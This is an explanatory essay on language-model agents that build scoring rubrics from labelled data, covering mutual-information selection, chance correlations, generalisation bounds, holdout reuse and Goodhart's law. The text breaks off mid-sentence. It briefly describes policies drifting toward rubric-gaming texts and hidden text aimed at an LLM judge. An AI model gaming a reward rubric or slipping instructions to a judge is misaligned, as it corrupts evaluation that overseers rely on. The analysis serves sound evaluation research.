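# Language-model agents that search for evaluation criteria: how Goodhart's law affects the rubric, and what checks help

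## How an agent searches for scoring criteria

Some systems built on large language models write their own scoring rubrics. They start from a collection of texts that each have a recorded score, propose readable features that might explain the scores, measure those features, and keep the ones that best predict the scores. A typical user is a review site, which may have thousands of product reviews, each with a count of the readers who marked it helpful. Its operators want to show the best reviews first and explain in plain words what makes them the best. A neural network trained on the votes can rank the reviews, but editors can't see why it ranks them as it does, whereas they can read, dispute and change a short list of features.

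Papers use different terms for much the same things. A *criterion* is a readable feature of a text, such as "gives actionable advice", that someone can measure as a number; many papers call it a "feature" or "metric". A *rubric* is a set of weighted criteria that together give a text one score. The *search agent* is the language-model system that proposes criteria, measures them on data and keeps some of them. The *target score* is the recorded number the agent tries to predict, such as helpful votes, a human rating or a click-through rate (the share of people who click on a text after a site shows it to them). *Quality* is what the site's operators hope the target score measures, though it does so only imperfectly.

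Votes are therefore a *proxy* for quality, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. A rubric fitted to votes is a proxy for that proxy. The standard warning about proxies is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, in which an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The law now means, more broadly, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or programs select on it or optimise it.

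### From reviews to a table of candidates

Lan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoQual*, describe a search agent in enough detail to follow it from start to finish, prompts included. They sampled 2,000 Amazon reviews from each of four product categories, with helpful votes as the target score, and 20,000 restaurant reviews from the Chinese services platform Meituan, with click-through rate as the target score. Formally, AutoQual receives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of a review and its target score, and looks for the set $S$ of $k$ criteria whose values $F_S$ carry the most information about the scores $Y$:

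$$S^* = \arg\max_{|S|=k} I(Y; F_S)$$

Here $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Quality appears nowhere in the formula.

To generate its first candidate criteria, AutoQual prompts a language model to invent several evaluators with different tastes, such as a critical user and a product manager. The model then plays each role in turn and proposes criteria from that point of view, each in about 30 words. This stage doesn't use votes, so the proposals are based on a description of the task and what the model has learned about good reviews.

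The data supply the rest. AutoQual draws samples of high-scoring and low-scoring reviews and gives the model three separate jobs: name the common strengths of the high scorers, name the common flaws of the low scorers, and name what most distinguishes the two groups. A further prompt merges duplicates from both sources and tidies the wording. (In the authors' own tests, removing the contrast between high and low scorers hurt prediction more than removing the invented roles.)

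In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead fill the pool by combining the output of four discovery methods. One of them, HypotheSAEs, works in nearly the reverse order. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into many separate signals, and keeps the signals that best predict the labels. A language model then describes what the texts where each signal is strong have in common.

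AutoQual then builds a tool to measure each candidate. A language model chooses whether to use code or a prompt. For code, it writes a Python function that takes the text and returns a number. For anything that needs interpretation, it writes a prompt that has another language model score the text from 1 to 10. A language model used to assess whether, or how far, a text meets a criterion is called a *judge* (some papers say "verifier"). AutoQual can also test a new tool on a few reviews, without using any human marks. It shows a language model the reviews and the tool's output, and the model either accepts the tool or sends it back for another draft, up to a fixed number of drafts.

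Once a tool is final, AutoQual runs it on the whole dataset. This produces a table with one row per review, one column per candidate criterion and one column of target scores.

### Choosing ten criteria by mutual information

Mutual information starts from uncertainty. For a quantity $Y$ with a handful of possible values, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits. The mutual information between $Y$ and a criterion $F$ is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once $F$ is known:

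$$I(Y;F) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F)$$

Suppose half of all reviews are long, and that 80% of the long reviews and 20% of the short ones are popular. Half of all reviews are then popular, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given review is popular. Knowing the review's length reduces that uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, so length carries about 0.28 bits of information about popularity.

Picking the ten criteria with the highest individual values would be a poor method, since the ten might all measure the same thing. AutoQual picks its first criteria by mutual information and every later one by *conditional* mutual information, which measures what a criterion adds to the set $S$ already chosen:

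$$I(Y;F \mid F_S) = H(Y \mid F_S) - H(Y \mid F_S, F)$$

Suppose a second criterion, "contains measurements", holds for exactly the long reviews. On its own, it also provides 0.28 bits. Once length is in the set, it adds no information and scores zero. The chain rule gives $I(Y;F_S,F) = I(Y;F_S) + I(Y;F \mid F_S)$, so the criterion with the largest conditional value also most increases the information in the whole set.

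*Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (Beraha, Metelli and colleagues, 2019) gives a sound argument for choosing this way. It proves that, for an ideal predictor that can learn any relationship, dropping a group of features raises the smallest achievable mean squared error by at most $2B^2$ times their conditional mutual information with the target score, given the remaining features. Here $B$ is a bound on the absolute value of the target score, and information is measured in natural-log units. If the conditional mutual information is zero, dropping the features does not raise this error.

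The guarantee weakens when the predictor is simple, as it is in AutoQual. Lan and colleagues feed the chosen criteria into a linear regression to show what the criteria can do by themselves. Beraha and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, $X_1 = Z$ and $X_2 = e^Z$, and a target that is a weighted sum of both. Each feature determines the other, so each has a conditional mutual information of about zero given the other, and the selection rule treats one as redundant even though a linear model needs both. Conversely, mutual information has no sign and picks up curved relationships, so a criterion that helps up to a point and then hurts can score well in the selection but get a regression weight near zero.

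With 60 candidate criteria (an invented figure, for scale), there are about 75 billion possible sets of ten, too many to check. AutoQual instead uses a *beam search*, which keeps several partial answers at once. It starts a separate set from each of the five criteria with the highest mutual information. It then repeatedly adds to each set the candidate with the highest conditional mutual information until the set holds ten, and picks the set with the highest joint mutual information. As Lan and colleagues describe it, this amounts to five separate greedy searches. With 60 candidates, one pass takes 2,535 comparisons, all against the same column of target scores.

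The agent also has to estimate these quantities from a finite sample. Lan and colleagues use scikit-learn, a software library, for a nearest-neighbour estimator that works from the distances between similar data points. An estimate can be above zero even when a criterion has no real link to the votes. An apparent link that is present in the sample but not in new data is called a *chance correlation*. The more criteria an agent tries, the more chance correlations it can choose from.

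### Reflection, memory and the data behind the feedback

After selecting ten criteria, AutoQual prompts the language model to look for gaps and propose new criteria that could complement them, giving it the current list and a performance score for each criterion. In the paper's main text, these scores are mutual information. The prompt printed in the appendix instead lists Spearman correlations from highest to lowest, which measure how well two rankings agree. The difference matters somewhat in practice because a Spearman correlation describes a criterion on its own and leaves out what it adds to the other nine. Either way, the model receives numbers computed from the target scores. AutoQual then creates tools and columns for the new criteria, reruns the beam search on the larger pool, and repeats the cycle for a preset number of rounds.

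The agent keeps a working memory of the criteria it has tested and their scores. It can also keep a long-term memory across tasks. When a search ends, AutoQual stores a summary of the problem, the final ten criteria and their mutual information. A later search on a different kind of text can use these summaries to propose its first criteria. Lan and colleagues turned off the long-term memory in their main experiments and tested it separately.

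*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) uses a more aggressive form of feedback. Its agent proposes about 90 criteria per round for 15 rounds, and at most ten of these roughly 1,350 candidates can be selected. Between rounds, it shows the language model specific mistakes. In one example about crowdfunding, the current model had given a 35% chance of success to a project that succeeded and 62% to one that failed, and the language model is asked to design a feature that separates the two. In the paper's tests, the search found good criteria sooner with this feedback than without it. The feedback also gives the agent a lot of information about individual rows of the data.

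A *validation set* is labelled data that an agent gets feedback from while it searches. A *holdout set* is labelled data that neither the agent nor its feedback uses until the search is over. Spangher and colleagues split their data 80/10/10, using the first two parts to discover criteria and tune prompts and the last only to score the trained models. They also split by context, so that answers to the same question stay together. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a different kind of search that also keeps the two sets separate. Its system, RubricForge, repeatedly rewrites a rubric against labelled runs of software agents, then freezes the text and applies it to runs that were not used in the rewriting.

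Lan and colleagues do not describe such a division. They describe running the tools and calculating the mutual information on the whole dataset, which also includes the high- and low-scoring samples that inspired some of the candidate criteria. The agent can therefore use the same review to come up with a criterion and then to help confirm it.

### What happens to review length

The first of the ten criteria AutoQual lists for the clothing, shoes and jewelry category is review length, "the total word count of the review". The paper doesn't give this criterion's intermediate scores, but the algorithm determines which stages it must have gone through, and errors can occur at each one.

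The target score can cause problems before the search begins. A raw count of helpful votes depends on how many people saw the review, so one that has been at the top of a page for three years will collect more votes than a better one from last week. If the older reviews also happen to be longer, length will predict votes even if no reader cared about it. Barlier and Skrlj reduce this problem by predicting a ratio. For their Amazon book reviews, the target is whether at least 70% of the votes were "helpful", and they drop reviews with fewer than five votes. This removes much of the effect of exposure but leaves some noise. A review with exactly five votes needs four helpful ones to count as helpful, so a single reader can decide the label.

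Next, length has to be proposed as a criterion. An invented evaluator might propose it, or it might come from comparing high and low scorers, if the high scorers in the sample are longer. The risk at this stage is mostly that the pool of proposed criteria lacks an important one. For example, readers may value reviews that answer a question the product page leaves open. If no prompt produces that idea, the search cannot keep it and will instead keep criteria that correlate with it. Length is a likely substitute because it correlates with many things.

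The way the criteria are measured then gives length an advantage, regardless of whether readers value it. A Python function counts words perfectly, while a judge that scores "detail specificity" from 1 to 10 makes mistakes. If readers rewarded only detail and the set included a perfect measure of it, length would add no information and the selection rule would drop it. But when the judge makes mistakes, word count still carries some information about the detail the judge missed, so its conditional mutual information stays above zero and the rule can select it. Both criteria are in the clothing list, which would be expected whether or not length matters to readers.

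The selection step measures only how much each candidate reduces uncertainty about votes, so a criterion that correlates with votes by chance in the sample can pass. Length is more likely to be a *confounded criterion*, one that predicts the target score in new data too, but for a reason other than quality. Spangher and colleagues similarly define a spurious feature as one that predicts labels without capturing the construct the researcher wants to measure, such as the time of day of a post. A holdout set will expose most chance correlations, because they disappear in new reviews, but it won't expose a confounded criterion, which still predicts votes there. Detecting one requires other evidence, such as a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of a text that are meant to differ in only one feature. For length, the pair would be a review and a copy padded without adding anything new.

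Finally, the model receives feedback. It sees length and its good score on the list of successful criteria, and uses that list to come up with more. Lan and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds criteria about concreteness effective and then proposes "presence of statistical evidence". Length might similarly lead to paragraph counts or sentence counts. If length succeeded for a bad reason, these related criteria may succeed for the same reason, and their similarity will look like corroboration. With long-term memory switched on, the agent can also apply what it learned on clothing to office products.

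### Choosing criteria and then using them

During the search, the agent picks the criteria that best predict the scores of a fixed set of reviews. The reviews don't change, so the worst possible result is a wrong description of what readers like. Using the finished rubric is a separate step with its own risks. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes both steps. Its system first generates criteria and combines them by regression to match human ratings, using fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. The combined score then serves as a reward for optimising another system.

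Goodhart's law can apply both during the search for criteria and during the rubric's use. The search selects criteria by their predictive score, which is a proxy for a real connection to quality. When the rubric is in use, the proxy is the score it gives, and the selection is among texts.

How a proxy is used also matters, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention. They write $G(s)$ for the true goal in a state $s$ and $M(s)$ for the proxy. A regulator who *selects* keeps only the states where $M(s)$ exceeds some threshold and leaves the states themselves unchanged. A regulator who *intervenes* changes the states, which can break the causal connection that made $M$ informative. Ranking existing reviews by a rubric is selection. Meituan used AutoQual's criteria this way in a live trial, which slightly raised reading and purchases. If the rubric includes length, long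 reviews move up the page, and many of them may well deserve it, since length often accompanies detail. But readers then see more long reviews and vote on what they see, so the next batch of target scores partly reflects the ranking.

Using the discovered criteria to reward writers or train a model is an intervention, because it can change the texts being scored. Lan and colleagues suggest that the criteria could serve as guidelines for people who write reviews, but a guideline that favours length encourages padding. The same problem arises with a *policy* (a model being trained to score well on a rubric), except that a policy may try thousands of variations and drift toward those that score highest. Length can be useless as writing advice even when it is a passable criterion for sorting reviews by people who didn't know about it. Lan and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately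 use the discovered criteria to engineer poor or harmful content that ranks highly.

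## What theory says about choosing criteria by predictive score

Review length could be in the clothing rubric because of luck, because older reviews get extra exposure, or because it reflects something readers value. Its predictive score doesn't show which. Theory can help quantify the effects of luck and exposure, with luck the easiest to quantify. It also describes what tends to happen once writers know the rubric. Most of this theory is older than language-model agents.

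### The best of many useless criteria

Suppose a criterion has no connection with votes at all, so that each review's value might as well come from a dice roll. In a finite sample, its correlation with the votes will still almost never be exactly zero. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution for two unrelated, normally distributed quantities. With $n$ labels, the squared sample correlation follows a Beta$(1/2, (n-2)/2)$ distribution, which has a mean of $1/(n-1)$. The correlation itself therefore varies around zero with a standard deviation of

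$$\sigma_r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

This is about 0.11 with 80 labels and 0.022 with 2,000. These are roughly the sample sizes of *AutoMetrics* and AutoQual.

With 80 labels, a single useless criterion has roughly a 0.3% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.31. But a search agent tries many criteria and keeps the best, and the largest of many random draws is usually far above the average. For $M$ draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is at most $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ standard deviations above the mean. For 200 independent draws, it is about 2.75. With 80 labels, the standard deviation of a useless criterion's correlation is about 0.11, so the best of 200 independent useless criteria will show a correlation of about $2.75 \times 0.11 \approx 0.31$ on average. With 2,000 labels, this falls to about 0.06. If the agent also accepts criteria that predict votes negatively, the figure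 for 80 labels rises to about 0.33.

A correlation of 0.31 is high enough for a useless criterion to be chosen over a real one. A criterion whose true correlation with votes is 0.30 would score lower than the best of those 200 useless ones about half the time. With 2,000 labels, this would practically never happen.

The number of labels matters more than the number of candidates. The expected best correlation grows slowly with the number of useless candidates. With 80 labels, going from 200 to 10,000 raises it from about 0.31 to a little over 0.4. Adding labels narrows the whole distribution of correlations in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. An agent that proposes 1,350 criteria, as Barlier and Skrlj's does, and has thousands of labels is in a much better position than one that proposes 50 criteria and has 80 labels.

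A rubric usually combines several criteria, which makes matters worse. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, study the highest correlation that any weighted combination of $s$ useless features out of $p$ can reach with the target. If the features are independent and the sample is large enough, $n$ times the square of this correlation behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest of $p$ squared standard normal draws. For ten criteria out of 200 that sum is about 55. With 2,000 labels, ten useless criteria can therefore reach a combined correlation of about $\sqrt{55/2000} \approx 0.17$, nearly three times what the best single one reaches. (At 80 labels the approximation is too crude to use, though the problem is certainly bigger there.)

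To illustrate the problem, Fan and colleagues used 47,292 genetic measurements from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene. A standard method kept 25 of the measurements, and its fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. They point out that this should be compared with the best fit to pure noise using 25 measurements, given the same number of people and the same number of measurements to choose from. The score from a criterion search should also be compared with a noise baseline like this one rather than with zero.

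AutoQual ranks criteria by mutual information rather than correlation, but the same thing happens. For normally distributed quantities, a correlation of 0.31 corresponds to about 0.07 bits of mutual information. AutoQual also picks a new maximum at every step of its beam search, so luck can affect the choice of the tenth criterion as well as the first.

Only choices that use the labels add to the count of candidates. When AutoQual redrafts a measuring tool because a language model finds its output implausible, it doesn't use the votes, so the redrafting doesn't favour versions that predict them by luck. If someone tried five wordings of a prompt and kept the one that best predicted votes, all five would count, even if the final list included only one. Finance has the same problem on a larger scale, because analysts can test millions of trading strategies on historical prices. *The Deflated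 Sharpe Ratio* (2014) warns that analysts will expect too much of a strategy if they don't control for the number of trials behind its discovery.

### When the candidates resemble one another

The figure of 0.31 assumes independent candidates, but an agent that has just had success with "concreteness" will propose several similar criteria. Positive correlation between candidates lowers the expected best correlation, because similar criteria tend to have similar chance correlations with the labels. If all 200 useless criteria correlate at $\rho$ with one another, the expected best correlation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With 80 labels, it drops from 0.31 to about 0.22 at $\rho = 0.5$ and to about 0.14 at $\rho = 0.8$.

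A real pool is unlikely to be so uniform, and a cluster of near-duplicates does little to lower the largest chance correlation if the rest of the pool is varied. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 useless features, first all independent and then with 500 of them correlated at 0.8, using samples of 50, 100 and 200. The distribution of the largest chance correlation changed only modestly. This makes sense because the other 500 features were still independent, and the largest chance correlation among 500 independent features is only about 6% lower than among 1,000.

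*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) measures redundancy with an effective number of candidates,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2}$$

where $K$ is the actual number and the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of the candidates' correlation matrix. For independent candidates $K_{\text{eff}} = K$, and for exact copies it is 1. For 200 candidates that all correlate at 0.5, it is about 4. It would be a mistake to treat such a pool as four independent criteria, though. The best of four would reach only about 0.12 with 80 labels, against the 0.22 that the pool really reaches. The measure describes how redundant a pool is, and it can badly understate how far its best member will stand out by chance.

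Similar criteria also provide less corroboration than their number suggests. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, shows that when repeated positive results share a correlation $\varrho$, the effective number of independent results levels off at $1/\varrho$ as more accumulate. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 trials provide no more evidence than about ten independent ones. At 0.5, which seems plausible for variants of one idea, the limit is two. An agent that finds that twenty criteria related to concreteness all predict votes has then learned about as much as it would from two independent successes.

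### Counting the outcomes of a search

The discussion so far has assumed that each candidate criterion is tested once against the labels. A search agent tests some criteria, sees the results and then proposes more, so chance in the earlier results affects which criteria it proposes later. The usual way to bound the resulting overfitting is to count how many different outcomes the whole process could have produced.

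For a single rubric that somebody fixed before seeing the labels, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) limits how far its average loss in the sample can stray from its average loss in new data. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, like the share of reviews the rubric puts in the wrong half of the ranking. The probability of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If the search can end in any of $M$ rubrics, the probability that at least one of them has such a gap is at most $M$ times larger. Setting this to a small tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

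$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for all $M$ rubrics at once, so the bound holds for the rubric the agent picks, however it picks it. This form of the bound comes from Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, who trace the idea to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. It is called a *description-length* bound because $\log_2 M$ is the number of bits needed to specify which of the $M$ rubrics the agent picked.

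There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 criteria from a fixed pool of 100, so specifying one set takes 44 bits. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.09 for 2,000 labels and 0.46 for 80. For one rubric fixed in advance, it is 0.03 and 0.15. Choosing from all those sets therefore only triples the bound, which is tolerable with 2,000 labels but not with 80. If a rubric sorted 90% of the 80 reviews correctly, the bound would still allow it to be no better than a coin flip on new ones.

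The calculation leaves out the weights on the criteria. If a regression fits the weights on separate data, each set of criteria has only one set of weights, so the count doesn't change. But if the search tunes the weights on the same labels, the count has to include the possible combinations of weights. Allowing 20 possible values for each of the ten weights raises the margin at 2,000 labels from 0.09 to about 0.13.

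These are worst-case margins, and the typical gap should be smaller. Two rubrics that share nine criteria make many of the same mistakes, but the bound treats each rubric as a separate chance of error. *PAC-Bayes* bounds refine the count by giving tighter guarantees to outcomes with shorter descriptions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies these bounds to adapted judges, some with descriptions a thousand times longer than others. The guarantees were consistently tighter for the more compressed adaptations, whereas an ordinary validation bound gives two judges with the same held-out error the same guarantee regardless of description length.

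### Why the count fails if the agent has seen the labels

The formula requires the $M$ outcomes to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. As an extreme case, suppose an agent reads 80 reviews with their votes and notices that the popular ones happen to mention a zip, a niece or a Tuesday. It proposes mentioning any of these as its only criterion and tests it on the same 80 reviews, where it scores very well. $M$ is larger than 1 even though the pool contains one candidate, because the agent would have written a different criterion if the votes had been different, and $M$ has to include everything it might have written.

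AutoQual has this problem with the criteria it gets by comparing high and low scorers, but not with those from its invented evaluators. For the criteria that come from comparisons, the size of the final pool gives almost no information about $M$.

Bertran and colleagues give a version of the bound that counts every possible message of at most $B$ tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, so $(B+1)\ln|V|$ replaces $\ln M$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2,000 labels, the margin for a 32-token rubric is about 0.31. A rubric of ten criteria with 30 words each might run to 400 tokens, and its margin exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The count includes far more texts than an agent would write, because nearly all strings of 400 tokens are gibberish. Bertran and colleagues suggest weighting messages by how likely a language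 model is to produce them, but say that how to construct such a weighting for agents' prompts is still an open question.

A less demanding solution is to write the pool of criteria using one part of the data and select from it using another. The pool then doesn't depend on the second part, so the count of 17 trillion is valid again.

The margin stays valid only until the agent gets feedback and writes more criteria. Suppose the agent sees ten scores with three decimals after each round. There are $10^{30}$ possible combinations of scores, and each could lead it to write different criteria. To cover all of these criteria, the margin at 2,000 labels must grow from 0.09 to about 0.16 after one round and about 0.31 after five.

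Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who overfits a holdout set despite using a procedure that looks careful. They generated 10,000 features unrelated to a yes-or-no label, with 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 for the holdout set. The analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. A classifier then took a simple vote among the 500 strongest features. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

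About 5% of the useless features, or about 500, pass the double test by luck. Their correlations with the holdout labels average only about 0.015, but all are in the right direction on these examples, so together they give about 63% accuracy. The analyst used the same held-out data to choose the features and to check the classifier, which made the second check worthless. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, doesn't solve this if the analyst uses the same data for both steps.

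### Giving the agent less feedback

If feedback lets an agent fit the quirks of its validation set, one solution is to give it less feedback. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a procedure that compares each result on the training set with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, and the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. In their simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, although the settings were looser than the proof requires.

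*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the public leaderboards of prediction competitions, where participants submit predictions, see a score and try again. A participant can easily cheat by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping those that score better than chance, and submitting their majority vote. After $k$ submissions, an ordinary leaderboard with $n$ labels can be wrong by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the leaderboard score rose steadily while the answers remained no better than random on other data.

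Their Ladder gives a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin $\eta$. Otherwise it just repeats the previous best. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, there can be at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. To reconstruct everything the participant has seen, it is enough to know when the improvements came and what the scores were, so the number of possible histories stays manageable. With a well-chosen $\eta$, the error in the best score is at most on the order of

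$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if participants choose all their submissions in advance.

The Ladder achieves this by keeping an accurate score only for the best submission so far. This restriction matters because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can stay accurate on many more than $n^2$ questions when each may depend on earlier answers. With the Ladder, an agent searching for criteria could learn that its new rubric is the best yet, but it couldn't see a table of scores for every criterion, which AutoQual's reflection step uses.

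Bertran and colleagues go further and return a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". If the agent makes at most $T$ submissions, the first always counts as an improvement, so the $j$-th improvement can come about in at most

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

ways. Putting $N_j$ in place of $M$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)/(2n)}$, where the $\delta_j$ are shares of the total risk. For 50 submissions, up to seven improvements and 5,000 labels, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With the same settings, the seventh would have a margin of about 7 points with 2,000 labels and 37 points with 80.

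The criteria can be of any length and as inventive as the agent can make them, because the bound depends on the number of possible feedback histories and not on the length of the text. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents searched about as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores. But the guarantee assumes that the feedback bits are the agent's only source of information about the validation labels, so an agent that compares high and low scorers has to do so on separate data. If the language model saw the same reviews and votes during training, it has additional information about the labels that nobody can count. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that data collected after the model's training would address it more directly.

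Restarting the search also increases the number of labels needed. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when participants hold several accounts, the number of labels the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten runs of a search agent with different prompts, all scored on one validation set, are much like ten accounts.

### Confounding survives any amount of data

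The results above concern the gap between a criterion's score on the sample and its score on new data. A confounded criterion has no such gap, so none of the bounds can detect it.

An invented example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the target score $T$ depends equally on a review's quality $Q$ and its exposure $E$:

$$T = 0.6\,Q + 0.6\,E + \text{noise}$$

Quality and exposure are independent, and all three have a variance of 1, which leaves 0.28 for the noise. The agent has two candidates. "Gives actionable advice" correlates 0.5 with quality and has nothing to do with exposure. "Mentions the product's original release" correlates 0.7 with exposure, because older reviews have had more time to collect readers, and has nothing to do with quality. Neither is related to the noise. Their correlations with the target score are then

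$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

so the agent picks the original-release criterion first.

Searches make this mistake more often when they have more data. With 80 labels, sampling error sometimes reverses the order, so the original-release criterion comes first in about four searches out of five. With 2,000 labels, it comes first almost every time.

The agent will also keep the advice criterion, since it adds information. If the two criteria are independent of each other, a linear regression gives them weights in proportion to 0.42 and 0.30. The resulting rubric predicts votes better than either criterion does, but tracks quality much less well than advice alone:

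| Rubric | Correlation with target score | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Original release only | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Both, weighted by regression | 0.52 | 0.29 |

If all the quantities are normally distributed, the top 10% of reviews ranked by advice alone average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in quality, while the top 10% ranked by the combined rubric average only 0.51. The combined rubric would still score higher on a holdout set, and it would be the right choice if the aim were to predict votes.

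A better analysis of the same table would not help. If we swap the names "quality" and "exposure" in the formula, every number the agent can see stays the same, but the original-release criterion is now the one that tracks quality. Telling these two cases apart requires information from outside the table.

In this example, a record of how many people saw each review would be enough to choose the right criterion. Among reviews with equal exposure, the original-release criterion has no correlation with votes, and the correlation for advice rises to about 0.38. A better target score would also help. If exposure had a weight of 0.2 in the formula instead of 0.6, the original-release criterion would correlate only 0.14 with the target, and advice would have a much higher correlation. When exposure is the main worry, a few hundred labels from readers who were each assigned a review at random may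 be a better use of money than another 10,000 labels of the same kind.

Manheim and Garrabrant list this situation as an "ignored additional cause" in their catalogue of ways proxies fail. They model a metric centred on $X + \text{Goal}$, where $X$ is something the metric's user has overlooked. If $X$ behaves like ordinary random error, it only makes the metric noisier. In a criterion search, $X$ does more harm than noise would, because it leaves traces in the text that the agent can find and reward.

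### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures under Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Any of them can occur in a criterion search, though mostly at different points.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when someone selects on a proxy $M$ that equals the goal $G$ plus random noise. An option with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and some noise in its favor, so its true value is predictably lower than its measured one. This already happens when the agent chooses criteria. Suppose the true correlations of a pool of criteria are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. A criterion with a measured correlation of 0.40 on 80 labels has an expected true correlation of about 0.18. With 2,000 labels, the expected value is 0.38. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this effect is unavoidable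 with any inexact metric. It is fairly harmless by itself, since the criterion with the highest score still has the highest expected true correlation if all the scores are equally noisy.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A rubric is at risk when its weights are applied to texts unlike those in the sample. For example, a regression fitted to reviews of 20 to 400 words may show that each extra word helps a little. It would then predict a high score for a 4,000-word review, even though readers would lose patience with it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of oversimplified model from a change of regime, where even a model that is correct within the familiar range fails outside it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. A judge that scores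 from 1 to 10 has a similar limit, because it can't distinguish between texts that all deserve a 10.

*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Long reviews may do well because careful reviewers write reviews that are both long and useful. Padding a review then raises the proxy without making the review more useful, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe as metric manipulation. Intervening on a shared cause can also weaken the link between proxy and goal. In their example, two tests correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests, and a teacher who trains that skill in everyone makes each test a worse predictor of the other. An intervention can also change the system that the proxy measures. For example, building many windmills slows the wind that was used to decide where to put them. A ranking has a similar effect when it changes which reviews people see and vote on.

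*Adversarial* Goodhart starts once other people with their own goals know or can guess the rubric. If a site ranks reviews by length, a seller who wants buyers to see praise can commission long reviews full of it. The ranking then puts those reviews near the top of the page, where length and praise now go together even if they are unrelated across all reviews. If the site pays for high scores, people with no such agenda also have a reason to raise them. They may do so with something that no old review contained, such as hidden text addressed to the judge, so nobody could have found it by studying the old reviews.

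*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that its "regressional" category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. Goodhart was describing what happens when a government acts on a pattern, which is closer to the causal and adversarial variants. Distinguishing all four variants is still useful for a criterion search, because more labels reduce the error in choosing criteria but don't prevent padding.

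The models above also don't show how bad the outcome can get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls Manheim and Garrabrant's set of cases helpful but says they did not fully formalise the problem. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often that discrepancy is extreme.

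If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normal with equal variance, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean comes from the goal, however high the score. But if the discrepancy has a much longer tail than the goal, the most extreme scores come almost entirely from the discrepancy. This suggests some caution with criteria that have no upper limit. For example, word counts have a long tail while a judge's scores stop at 10, so a few extremely long reviews could easily take the top places in a ranking that uses both.

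### Rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

Suppose the site wants writers to respond to its rubric, and hopes they will respond by writing better reviews. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, analyse when a scoring rule can achieve this. In their model, a person with features $x$ faces a rule $f$ and makes whichever change $a$ gives the best balance of score and cost:

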